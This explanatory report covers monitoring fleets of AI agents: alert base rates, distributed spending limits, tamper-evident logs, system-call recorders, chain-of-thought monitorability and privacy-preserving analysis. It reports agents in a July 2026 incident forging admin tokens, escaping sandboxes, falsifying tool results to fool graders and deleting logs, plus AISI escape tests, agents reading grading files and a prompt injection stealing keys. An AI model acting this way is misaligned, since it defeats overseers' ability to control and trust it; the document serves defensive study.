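| Checks that must all raise an alarm | Real cases flagged | Honest operators flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
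| Two | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Three models that read the same prompts won't come close to the result in the last row, because an honest security company that tests its customers' networks may look suspicious to all of them. The checks should use different evidence, such as the prompts, the payment details and complaints from outside services. Anthropic used both automated safeguards and human investigators to identify the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

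An alert is also much more likely to be real once investigators have confirmed one case. Suppose they use its credentials and payment details to find 50 other accounts, five of which belong to the same campaign. The original detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would on average flag 4.5 of those five and 0.45 of the 45 honest accounts, so about 91% of its alerts would be real.

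## Can logs show what a fleet has acquired in total?

A fleet can build up spending or access in steps that are each too small to set off an alert. Suppose a company alerts its staff when any of its accounts spends more than $100 a day on AI agents. If 1,000 accounts each spend $90, the fleet spends $90,000 a day, or $2.7 million in 30 days, and nobody gets an alert. The logs record every dollar, so someone can find the total by adding up the right accounts. For passwords or running programs, adding up the logs can give the wrong total even if every log is complete.

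### What agents used and what they still hold

A *flow* is an amount over a period, such as the tokens a fleet used today. A *stock* is what exists at one moment, such as the accounts it has open at noon. The two are connected:

stock now = stock at the start + acquired since then − released, expired or revoked since then.

Session logs usually record what agents acquired. Much of what later happens to it takes place elsewhere, often after the session has ended.

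| Resource | Kind | What a session log usually shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Flow | Count for each model call | Calls that reported no usage |
| Money | Flow | Estimated cost | Refunds and corrections on the bill |
| Computing time | Flow | Start and end of each command | Programs that outlast the session |
| Storage | Stock | Uploads | Later deletion by the storage service |
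| Accounts | Stock | Sign-up | Closure by the service |
| Credentials | Stock | Response containing the credential | Expiry, revocation and copying |
| Permissions | Stock | Request for a new right | Later changes by an administrator |
| Running processes | Stock | Launch command | Crashes and restarts |

*Agent Contracts* (2026), a proposal for limiting what agents may use, points out that consumption is cumulative, so the used share of a budget never falls. The amount a fleet holds, however, can fall without any agent doing anything. Suppose 300 sessions each create a storage folder, and 250 of their logs contain a request to delete it. Subtracting gives 50 remaining folders, but the actual number could be zero if the storage service deletes folders after a week, or 70 if it failed to carry out 20 of the requests.

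Some credentials stay valid until somebody changes them, while others expire automatically, as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes. On 9 July, agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained access tokens for OpenAI's package store that were valid for a year. Such a token can remain valid for many months after the session in which an agent obtained it.

Agents can also inherit what earlier agents acquired. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents based on a different model, in a separate test run, found an encrypted signing key and code for forging access tokens that earlier agents had left in the package store. The new agents decrypted the key and used it to make themselves administrators again. An analyst who assumed that this run had started with nothing would have underestimated what its agents could do.

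### Counting what subagents use

Flows are easier to total, provided the analyst knows what each field counts. OpenAI's agent service reports token usage for each turn, along with the identifier of the subagent that did the work, which is empty for the main agent. An example record in the documentation lists 5,000 input tokens, 1,500 cached tokens, 900 output tokens and 200 reasoning tokens. The input count already includes the cached tokens, and the output count includes the reasoning tokens, so the total is 5,900, rather than the 7,600 obtained by adding all four numbers.

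These counts can change after they first appear, and OpenAI warns that they are not a final bill. Charges for tools, sandboxes and outside services are extra.

Claude Code's token and cost counters also separate the main agent from its subagents. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, describes the cost figure as an estimate. Anthropic's telemetry documentation, *Monitoring*, explains that programs started by Claude Code do not inherit the settings that determine where telemetry goes. If one of these programs calls a model itself, its usage won't reach the operator's records unless somebody sets up its telemetry separately.

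Even a correct token total can be hard to interpret. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 input tokens for every token it wrote, so counting input made its total 58 times as large. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found the reported token counts too unreliable for a fair comparison, so it compared systems by the budgets it had requested instead.

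*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source projects in which agents overspent. The most expensive case cost about $2,150. Khan searched specifically for such cases, so the collection doesn't show how common they are. One recurring cause is that subagents share a budget and check it at the same time. Suppose $10 is left and five subagents are each about to make a $4 call. If all five check the balance before any of them has paid, they will spend $20 in total.

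Khan reproduced this problem in a test. Agents with an ordinary shared counter overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which lets only one agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, they never did. The multi-agent study with the pilot just described also uses one ledger for all agents. It allows each call to write at most

min(B − C, c)

tokens, where B is the group's budget, C is what the group has written so far, and c is the limit for one call.

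A shared ledger keeps the total up to date as the agents work, but only for calls that pass through it. Khan notes that a spending cap at one provider can't limit the total across several, and that a provider may never report the usage for a response that the agent cancels partway.

### A thousand accounts just under the limit

If the company in the opening example keeps all its usage data in one database, it can replace the $100 alert with a daily sum. A model provider would first have to work out which of its customers' accounts belong together. The sum is harder to compute when the records are spread over many systems and sending every event to one place would be slow or expensive.

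Computer scientists call this problem distributed monitoring. Suppose k sites each keep their own count, and somebody wants to know when the total exceeds T. If no site has exceeded T/k, the total is at most

k × T/k = T.

If the total across k sites exceeds T, at least one site has exceeded T/k. With 1,000 accounts and T = $50,000, each account needs a limit of $50 to guarantee an alert when the total exceeds T. A limit of $100 guarantees an alert only once the total exceeds $100,000.

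If all the accounts spend $90 at a steady rate from midnight to midnight, they each reach $50 at 13:20, exactly when the total reaches $50,000. But the $50 limit produces false alarms. If one account spends $60 and the other 999 spend $20 each, the limit triggers an alert even though the total is only $20,040. This would happen often because real customers' spending is usually uneven.

*Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (Cormode, 2012) describes a remedy in which, when a site reaches its limit, a coordinator collects every site's current count and divides what is left of T equally among them. In the example with one heavy spender, that account reaches $50 when the others are at about $16.67, if all of them spend steadily. The total is then $16,700, which leaves $33,300, so each account may spend another $33.30 before the next check. No account reaches this new limit that day, so the company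 makes one check and raises no false alarm.

Each check requires a reply from all 1,000 accounts, so the number of messages grows quickly if a few heavy spenders keep triggering checks. *Algorithms for Distributed Functional Monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) describes a method that avoids most of these messages. In the first round, each account sends a short report every time it has spent another T/(2k), or $25. After receiving 1,000 reports, the coordinator starts a new round and halves the amount. The following table shows the result if every account spends $90 at a steady rate.

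| Round | An account reports after every further | Total when the round ends | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.00 | $25,000 | 06:40 |
| 2 | $12.50 | $37,500 | 10:00 |
| 3 | $6.25 | $43,750 | 11:40 |
| 7 | $0.39 | $49,609 | 13:14 |

If the company raises the alarm at the end of round 7, the total is always between $49,609 and $50,000, however unevenly the accounts spend. At the end of the first round, the accounts have reported $25,000 and each has less than $25 unreported, so the total is below $50,000. The same reasoning applies to every later round. The seven rounds take 7,000 reports, compared with about 50,000 if the accounts reported every dollar. On a day when one account spends $60 and the rest spend $20 each, the coordinator would receive only two reports.

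The guarantee depends on agents spending money in small amounts and on reports arriving immediately. A single $40,000 purchase could take the total far over the limit before anyone could react.

Cormode and colleagues proved that the amount of communication must grow at least in proportion to the number of accounts if the method must never make a mistake. If a small chance of error is acceptable, accounts can report at random, and the number of reports then depends on the required precision but not on the number of accounts. This could be useful to a provider with millions of accounts.

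### Why access does not add up

Suppose one agent finds a password and shares it with 499 others. All 500 session logs now contain the password, but the fleet has only one credential. In the July incident, an agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials on the message board. If all of the roughly 700 agents in the attack had read that message, adding up the credentials in their logs would have given a total of about 9,800 instead of 14.

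Adding can also understate what a fleet is able to do. Write R(P) for everything that somebody with the permissions P can do. Then

R(A) ∪ R(B) ⊆ R(A ∪ B),

which means that two agents who pool their permissions can do everything they could do separately and possibly more. If one agent can read the shop's customer database and another can publish web pages, neither can leak the database alone. Together they can, provided they have some way to pass the data on.

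Agents have combined credentials in this way. On 11 July they found a private key for Hugging Face's code repositories and, 46 minutes later, a key to its internal network. They then used the network connection to download source code. OpenAI writes that this connection gave them access to data that network restrictions otherwise protected, so the repository key alone would probably not have been enough.

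Dividing a limit among sites fails for quantities that aren't sums of the sites' values. In an example from Cormode, two sites hold numbers whose average is N, and the alarm should sound when 6N − N² exceeds 1. If the sites hold 0 and 6, the formula gives 0 for each site alone but 9 for their average of 3. Permissions are harder still, because there is often no formula for what they allow in combination.

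Purchase records don't show everything a fleet has acquired either. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The computer arrives at the right price but comes with an administrator's credential, and the payment record is the same as it would be for a harmless computer. In another example, an agent gets a refund and keeps the credential. In a third, agents register four workers under four names although the operator allows only one, and the workers don't appear in any spending total because they are free.

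Zhu and Wang propose withholding each new resource until software has checked the resource's actual permissions with the provider and compared them with everything the fleet already has. In a prepared test, their program accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The method requires every acquisition to pass through this software, so it can help an operator control its own agents but cannot detect what agents acquired by other routes.

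### Counting distinct credentials

An analyst has to count distinct values to avoid counting a shared password 500 times. Keeping a full list may be impractical, and companies may not want to exchange theirs. A *sketch* is a short summary that still allows a good estimate of the count.

In one common type of sketch, each company uses the same hash function to turn every credential into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps only the 1,000 smallest numbers. The more distinct credentials there are, the smaller these numbers will be. If v is the largest of the 1,000, the estimated number of distinct credentials is 999/v. If v is 0.0111, the estimate is 90,000, with a typical error of about 3%. A shared password produces the same number at every company, so it counts once. To combine two sketches, an analyst merges the lists, removes duplicates and again keeps the 1,000 smallest, which gives the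 same result as if one company had seen all the credentials.

This type of sketch estimates how many credentials have ever appeared, not how many still work. If a service revokes a credential whose number is in the sketch, the analyst can delete that number but doesn't know which discarded number should replace it. *Monitoring of Domain-Related Problems in Distributed Data Streams* (2017) notes that counts are harder to monitor when they can fall. A sketch also counts an administrator's password the same as a guest's.

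### The inventory of 20 July

The most direct way to measure what a fleet has acquired is to inspect the systems that hold it. OpenAI's responders did this for their research infrastructure in the first hours of 20 July. They disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six pods (groups of programs that run together) that agents had started. METR's review covered transcripts only through 13 July, so these counts could not have come from it.

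An inventory can reveal an account even if the transcript of the session that created it is missing. But an inventory lists only what exists when it is taken. OpenAI's timeline records that at 17:11 on 19 July, hours before the clean-up, somebody deleted pods and storage volumes that agents had created, so agents had started more than the six pods that responders shut down. An inventory also can't show why an agent created an account, and it may not show which agent created it.

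Copying is a bigger problem because a copied password leaves nothing new to find. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. An inventory taken the next day would have found the same 956 secrets. Only the agents' transcripts or a log of who read the secrets could show that they were no longer safe.

The number of administrator accounts is also a poor measure of access. Removing 21 of the 22 would have left the agents with much the same power, and even removing all 22 would not have been enough while agents still had a working signing key, which they could use to make new administrator tokens. Responders therefore have to look for anything that can create access, as well as existing access. OpenAI also began to rebuild the whole affected cluster, which is safer than relying on a list being complete.

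Comparing an inventory with transcripts can expose gaps in both. Suppose the transcripts show that agents created 30 accounts and deleted five, but an inventory finds only 22 instead of the expected 25. Perhaps an employee deleted the missing three, or some of the 30 attempts failed without an error message. If the inventory had found 28 accounts, at least three would have come from activity that the transcripts don't contain.

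Even an operator's inventory of its own models can be incomplete. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down everything that used the affected family of research models. On 29 July they shut down another version from the same family, which they had missed, possibly because it received little traffic.

### What agents hold at other companies

OpenAI could not have found everything by inspecting its own systems, because agents had also stored files in an outside account and taken over a customer's rented sandbox. They connected the sandbox to Hugging Face's internal network, so records of it were spread across several companies. OpenAI had transcripts of the agents that controlled it, the cloud company Modal hosted it, and it presumably appeared as a connected device on Hugging Face's network.

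An operator can start with its bills, which should list the outside resources it pays for. Free accounts and other people's resources won't appear there. To find those, the operator can search the transcripts for every outside service that agents contacted and ask each one what still exists. The service may need an account name or credential to search for, and may refuse to share data about another customer. The answers give only a minimum, because an agent could have used one account to open another under a name that isn't in the operator's logs.

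## Can the logs themselves be trusted?

Every total and every link between sessions depends on complete and correct records. Records can be incomplete or incorrect in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

| Failure | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the event | A script opens 50 files, but the transcript lists only the command that started the script | A second record from another place |
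| A record disappeared | A container reset deletes the end of a transcript | Gaps in numbered entries, or a copy kept elsewhere |
| Somebody changed a record | An agent rewrites the entry that shows how it got an answer | A fingerprint of the original, stored out of the agent's reach |

A record can also be false from the start if somebody tampers with the information before it reaches the log, as happened in July 2026.

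### Altered results in the July transcripts

METR found clear evidence of altered tool results in at least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. In these places the transcript shows a command with a result that the command did not produce. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents hoped to make it look as if they had obtained their flags in the permitted way, but METR found no transcript in which an agent had altered results on a large scale to do this.

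The true number of alterations is probably higher, because METR's AI analysts missed several that METR knew about, and a skilful one would be the hardest to find. METR still thinks extensive hidden tampering is unlikely. If there were any, it would expect to see some cases between crude tests and perfect concealment, and it saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it relies partly on the same AI analysts.

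Many agents also wanted to remove older entries from their transcripts. METR found no case where this had worked by 13 July. Agents did edit and delete log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, which a separate mechanism had recorded.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". METR found the altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which conflicts with OpenAI's statement if it is taken literally. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document explains the difference.

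Both statements could still be true. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use logs other than the transcripts METR received. OpenAI may also mean only that nobody changed a log after the system wrote it, in which case the recorder would have correctly saved input that was already false. According to METR, OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no grader that read transcripts, so false transcripts could not have misled a grader in those tests.

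The two investigations disagree on the fairly narrow question of whether false results got into the logs that matter. Neither found a successful later edit, and both found that agents tried to fool automated graders much more than they tried to fool people. To settle the disagreement, somebody would have to compare the 96 transcripts with an independent record of what ran on those machines, if one exists.

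### Exposing a later edit

METR and OpenAI could say only that they had found no later edits to the logs. An operator can set up a log so that an outsider can test for such edits.

The method uses a cryptographic hash function. Like the hash functions used for sampling, it always gives the same output for the same input. Here the output, called a hash, is a short string, and nobody can in practice find two texts with the same one. In a *hash chain*, each hash covers the new entry and the previous hash:

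h₁ = H(e₁), and then hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Suppose the shop's log has four entries, and somebody later changes "40" to "4" in the third. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up failed orders | 3f0a | 3f0a |
| 2 | Read mail log | a812 | a812 |
| 3 | Sent 40 e-mails | 51c7 | 90be |
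| 4 | Ended session | c65d | 7b21 |

If the editor leaves the old hashes in place, entry 3 no longer matches its hash. But an editor who controls the whole log can recalculate the last two hashes and make the chain consistent again. The edit can then be detected only if somebody else has kept the original final hash, c65d. That person recalculates the chain, gets 7b21, and knows that something has changed, though not which entry. If the shop sends its latest hash to an outside auditor once an hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries unnoticed.

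Checking a long chain takes a lot of data. A *Merkle tree* reduces this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the log's software calculates

- a hash for each entry, L₁ to L₄;
- a hash for each pair, N₁₂ = H(L₁, L₂) and N₃₄ = H(L₃, L₄);
- one hash for the whole log, called the root, R = H(N₁₂, N₃₄).

The auditor keeps R. To prove later that entry 3 is unchanged, the shop hands over the entry, L₄ and N₁₂. The auditor hashes the entry to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get N₃₄, and combines that with N₁₂. If someone has changed the entry from 40 e-mails to 4, the result won't be R. This proof needs two extra hashes for a log of four entries and 20 for a log of a million.

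*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log of this kind whose owner can also prove that it has only grown. If the shop adds entries 5 to 8, the new root is H(R, N₅₈), where N₅₈ covers the four new entries. An auditor who has R needs only N₅₈ to check that the first four entries haven't changed. Proving that a random event is in a log of 80 million events might take 800 MB with a hash chain, but it took 3 KB with the paper's prototype. Auditors also have to compare their roots with one another, because the log's owner could otherwise show two versions to different people.

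METR could not rule out that agents had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it. If someone had stored such a root for the board outside OpenAI's research systems on 13 July, METR could have checked whether the earlier messages were still intact.

The 96 altered transcripts were already false when they were logged, so a hash would not have helped. A hash proves only that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it. It also can't show that an event is missing from the log because it was never recorded.

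It also doesn't prove who wrote an entry. Agents could post on the July board under any name, and on 13 July one reported that it had accidentally posted as another. Some then began to sign messages with cryptographic keys. Matching signatures show that two messages came from holders of the same key. METR counted at least 19 agents with such keys and 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the traffic excluding files. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

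### A second record from outside the agent

To find false or missing entries, an investigator needs a record that doesn't depend on the agent's own account. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent in its own virtual machine and records the network traffic and *system calls* of the agent and every program it starts. System calls are the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or contact a server.

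In one example, someone has added a malicious instruction to the guidance files that an agent uses to check a bibliography. The agent runs a script that uploads the user's private keys before doing the expected check. The transcript shows one command that finished without an error, but the system record shows a program opening a private key and then connecting to an unknown server.

Such a record can also clear an agent of suspicion. In another run, the transcript shows that a search script failed. The system calls confirm that the script contacted no server and opened none of the task's files.

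| Transcript | System record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| One command | The command, plus files and servers that the transcript doesn't mention | The command started a script that did more than its name suggests |
| A command and its result | No such command | Somebody falsified the entry, or the recorder missed the command |
| Nothing | A command | The transcript is incomplete, or a program from an earlier step was still running |

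A comparison like this would probably expose some of the altered results in METR's transcripts, but not all. If a command ran and only its output was false, a list of commands, files and servers would look normal.

An analyst making the comparison has to match system calls to steps in the transcript. AgentSight, a related tool that Bühler and colleagues discuss, does part of this by linking each action to the model's message that led to it. A second model then checks the combined record for problems.

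Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy's security rules on five kinds of attack, in 25 runs with a malicious instruction and 25 without. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14. It caught every case of data theft, destruction, overloading and malware. The four it missed were all backdoors, in which a script changed a setting in a folder that the agent was allowed to edit. AgentSpy could observe these changes, but none of its rules prohibited them. The other 32 runs produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 11%.

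The software also revealed behaviour that ordinary tests of the result do not detect. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test three times in a row. In 16 of them, reviewers found activity unrelated to the task, and in six of those the agent had read the files used for grading.

Twelve comparisons measured the overhead of monitoring, each with ten monitored and ten unmonitored runs of a task. None showed a statistically significant slowdown. In eight comparisons the median monitored run was faster, which must be due to chance because monitoring uses computing power. Running times varied so much that the test could detect only large effects, so a slowdown of a few per cent remains possible. It would matter more to a company with thousands of agents than to a single user.

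AgentSpy runs its recorders inside the same virtual machine as the agent and copies out their results after the run, so an agent that took over the machine might be able to change the results first. On 9 July, two of OpenAI's agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. Sending each log entry to another computer immediately would be safer, because an agent could then stop later entries but not rewrite earlier ones.

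An operator can also record traffic at a network gateway on a separate machine. A gateway can log when an agent contacted a server and how much data it sent, but it usually can't read encrypted content and doesn't record which local files the agent opened. In July, agents reached the internet through OpenAI's package store, so a gateway between the agents and the store would have listed the store as their destination. The operator would have needed another recorder between the store and the internet to see where the traffic went.

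### Can written reasoning show a motive?

Recorders outside the agent show what it did, but rarely why. For motives, investigators rely heavily on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, often called its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this text as a promising but imperfect way to detect bad intentions, and warned that it might not last. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

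The agents' reasoning was very informative in the July incident. They wrote openly about misleading the scorer, and METR noticed that they didn't seem interested in falsifying their reasoning, even while they experimented with falsifying their actions. They appeared to believe the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. This makes it more credible, because they had little reason to make it misleading. An agent that expects investigators to read its reasoning may write less openly.

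Newer models also need to write less down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

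*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, cites AISI figures showing that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that take about six. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate test on a wider range of tasks, puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the model did so well that the test could not measure its limit precisely. Deciding to hide an action may well take less thought than solving such a problem, so a model might be able to make that decision without leaving any written trace.

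AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they struggled to keep doing it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed to leave content out, the test doesn't show how often they hide things without being asked.

Models will probably become even harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and OpenAI expects this to happen as they become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training makes models better at reasoning without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted by The Stack, already reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability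 compared with earlier models.

Records of a model's actions can't yet fully replace records of its reasoning. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested refused in 64% of runs even with its safeguards switched off, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that required the most complicated actions. An investigator with weeks to work and several kinds of log should do better than a live monitor, but would still have to infer the model's motive.

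Some investigators can't read an agent's reasoning because, as Bühler and colleagues note, some providers return it encrypted. The operator then has only a transcript of the agent's actions.

Even when a model's reasoning is readable, finding an incriminating passage is much stronger evidence of a hidden purpose than finding none is of innocence. Suppose one in ten suspicious sessions has a hidden purpose, and the reasoning in 0.1% of innocent sessions wrongly suggests one. The table below shows how the evidence changes as models write down less of their reasoning.

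| Sessions with a hidden purpose that write it down | Probability of a hidden purpose if the reasoning mentions one | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.9% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 97.1% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 84.7% | 9.6% |

An explicit statement is still fairly strong evidence at 5%, but silence then hardly changes the original estimate of 10%. METR's scans found that the July agents only rarely and weakly reasoned about hiding from people. Because the agents wrote so openly about everything else, this is some evidence that few of them were trying to hide. It would be much weaker evidence if the model could plan without writing.

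## What does a view across sessions cost in privacy?

Written reasoning, payment details and network addresses help investigators because they reveal a lot about whoever is behind a session. Investigators can use an account number to link 200 sessions of a spying campaign, but they can just as easily use one to link a person's questions about a lump in March, sick pay in April and wills in May. Linking those conversations reveals the person's illness, even if each one reveals little about who wrote it.

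Agents also handle data about people who never chose to use them. The shop's logs contain its customers' names and addresses, and the model provider may receive these as part of the agent's requests. Anyone who combined the logs of many shops could track a customer across them.

Companies have developed several ways to study patterns across sessions without building such profiles. Depending on the method, an analyst studying a fleet can still learn a total over all sessions, a total per operator, how sessions are related, or why they are related.

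### Grouping conversations that nobody reads

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system with which Anthropic studies how people use its models. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. It has six steps:

1. *Extract facets.* A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out private details. Ordinary software computes simple facts such as the number of turns.
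2. *Embed.* The system turns each answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. *Cluster.* An algorithm called k-means groups conversations with similar embeddings. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centres, moves every centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
4. *Describe.* A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
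5. *Drop small clusters.* The system discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
6. *Audit.* Another model rates each description for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the system removes those with private information.

The fifth step matters most for fleets. If the shop's 300 sessions formed their own cluster, Clio would discard the cluster because all the sessions come from one account. If other shops had the same problem, the sessions might end up in a larger cluster about failed order confirmations, but nothing would show which sessions came from this shop.

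Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 to process 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, which is less than it cost METR to investigate a single transcript. To measure accuracy, they generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. It reached 84% on a second set about harmful topics. Reviewers also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and found 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left some topics out. Agents' transcripts are often much longer than chats, so their summaries may well be less accurate.

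The auditing model checked 5,000 conversations for private information at three stages. It found some in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. If clusters contained 100 conversations on average, as Anthropic assumes in its cost estimate, there were about 50 descriptions. Finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

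Anthropic has used Clio on agents since October 2024, when it checked a new model that could operate a computer for unexpected problems. In 2026 it ran Clio on about 250,000 Claude Code conversations for METR, which wanted to know how much time coding agents save. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the sample included only individual subscribers, not Team, Enterprise or API customers. The excluded customers probably run the largest fleets of agents.

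METR received only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Outside researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when Anthropic applied them to Claude users' conversations.

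Clio can therefore give totals, at least for common activities, but in research use it cannot break them down by operator. It can show that many sessions resemble one another, but not whether they were in contact.

### A successful attack on a copy of Clio

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private details from Clio's summaries by planting conversations among those it analyses. They attacked their own copy of the system instead of Anthropic's. In each test, they added an artificial conversation about a medical problem to 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to identify the disease.

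When the copy used Claude models, the best version of the attack named the right disease in 39 of 100 cases. A model using only the age, gender and symptom was right in 22. A more cautious version answered only when it identified the patient in a summary, which happened in 17 cases, and it was right in all of them.

The attack was much less effective in larger samples. With 100,000 chats, the cautious version found the disease in only 2 of 100 cases (95% interval 0.2% to 7%), even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Both answers were correct, but two are too few to show how reliable such answers are.

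Across four families of models, the cautious attack extracted the disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and the auditor flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the highest privacy rating, partly because an age, a gender and an illness are each common. This casts doubt on Clio's privacy results, which depend on the same kind of auditor. Tamkin and colleagues found Clio's auditor 98% accurate, but the private examples in that test were harmless descriptions with invented private details added, which may be easier to spot than an identifying combination of ordinary facts.

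Anthropic commissioned a separate audit before it published the results of the 2026 studies. It gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the cluster descriptions. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster.

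The audit did not cover conversations planted by an attacker. Anthropic considers this attack possible but impractical, because the attacker would not know the sampling period in advance and the planted conversations would have to be sampled, form a large enough cluster and get past human reviewers. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design beforehand, and that automated accounts already send AI companies huge numbers of conversations.

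Sampling seems to be Anthropic's best argument. If a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations, a particular person's conversation has a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and an attacker can't raise that chance by planting more conversations. An attack on one person would nearly always fail, though someone who targeted thousands of people might succeed with a few.

### How differential privacy works

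Even without an attacker, information can leak despite minimum group sizes. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium. Anthropic would suppress the figure for high frustration because the group is too small, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation.

*Differential privacy* deals with this by adding random noise to results, with a provable limit on what they reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two sets of records that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A randomised method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

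P(M(x) is in E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) is in E) + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure that can be zero. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, including one person's record can make any result at most e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the record was in the data could raise that estimate to at most about 15% after seeing the published result.

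The simplest method for publishing a count is the *Laplace mechanism*. It adds a random number z drawn with probability density

(1 / 2b) · e^(−|z| / b), where b = Δ / ε.

Here b is the scale of the noise, and Δ is the most one protected person or organisation can change the count. If the true count changes by Δ, the probability density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

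The amount of noise depends on who or what the company wants to protect. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Protected | Largest change to the count | Scale of the noise | 95% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who adds one session | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| An operator who may add 200 sessions | 200 | 400 | about 1,200 |

An error of 1,200 hardly matters in a total of a million sessions. But suppose about 40 sessions a week normally use a certain file-sharing site, and one week an operator sends 200 more there. With noise of scale 2, the published count will probably be between 234 and 246, so the jump is obvious. With noise of scale 400, nobody could detect the jump from the published count.

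Better analysis of the published results cannot solve this, because differential privacy limits every possible test. If the method protects whole operators at ε = 0.5, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can detect any one operator's fleet at most 8.2% of the time (e^0.5 × 5%). The guarantee is the same for a person with 200 private conversations and an operator with 200 coordinated sessions, so protecting the person also hides the operator's fleet.

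Larger groups can still be visible. Ten operators with 200 sessions each would add 2,000 to the count, five times the scale of the noise. An operation like the one Anthropic reported, with 24,000 fraudulent accounts, would probably stand out too if each account counted as a separate operator.

A company can reduce the noise by limiting how much each user adds to the count. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, adds up what each user contributes to a set of topics and scales it down if it exceeds a fixed limit. If the count includes at most five sessions per operator, the noise scale falls from 400 to 10. But an operator with 200 sessions then adds only five to the total, so the fleet is no easier to see.

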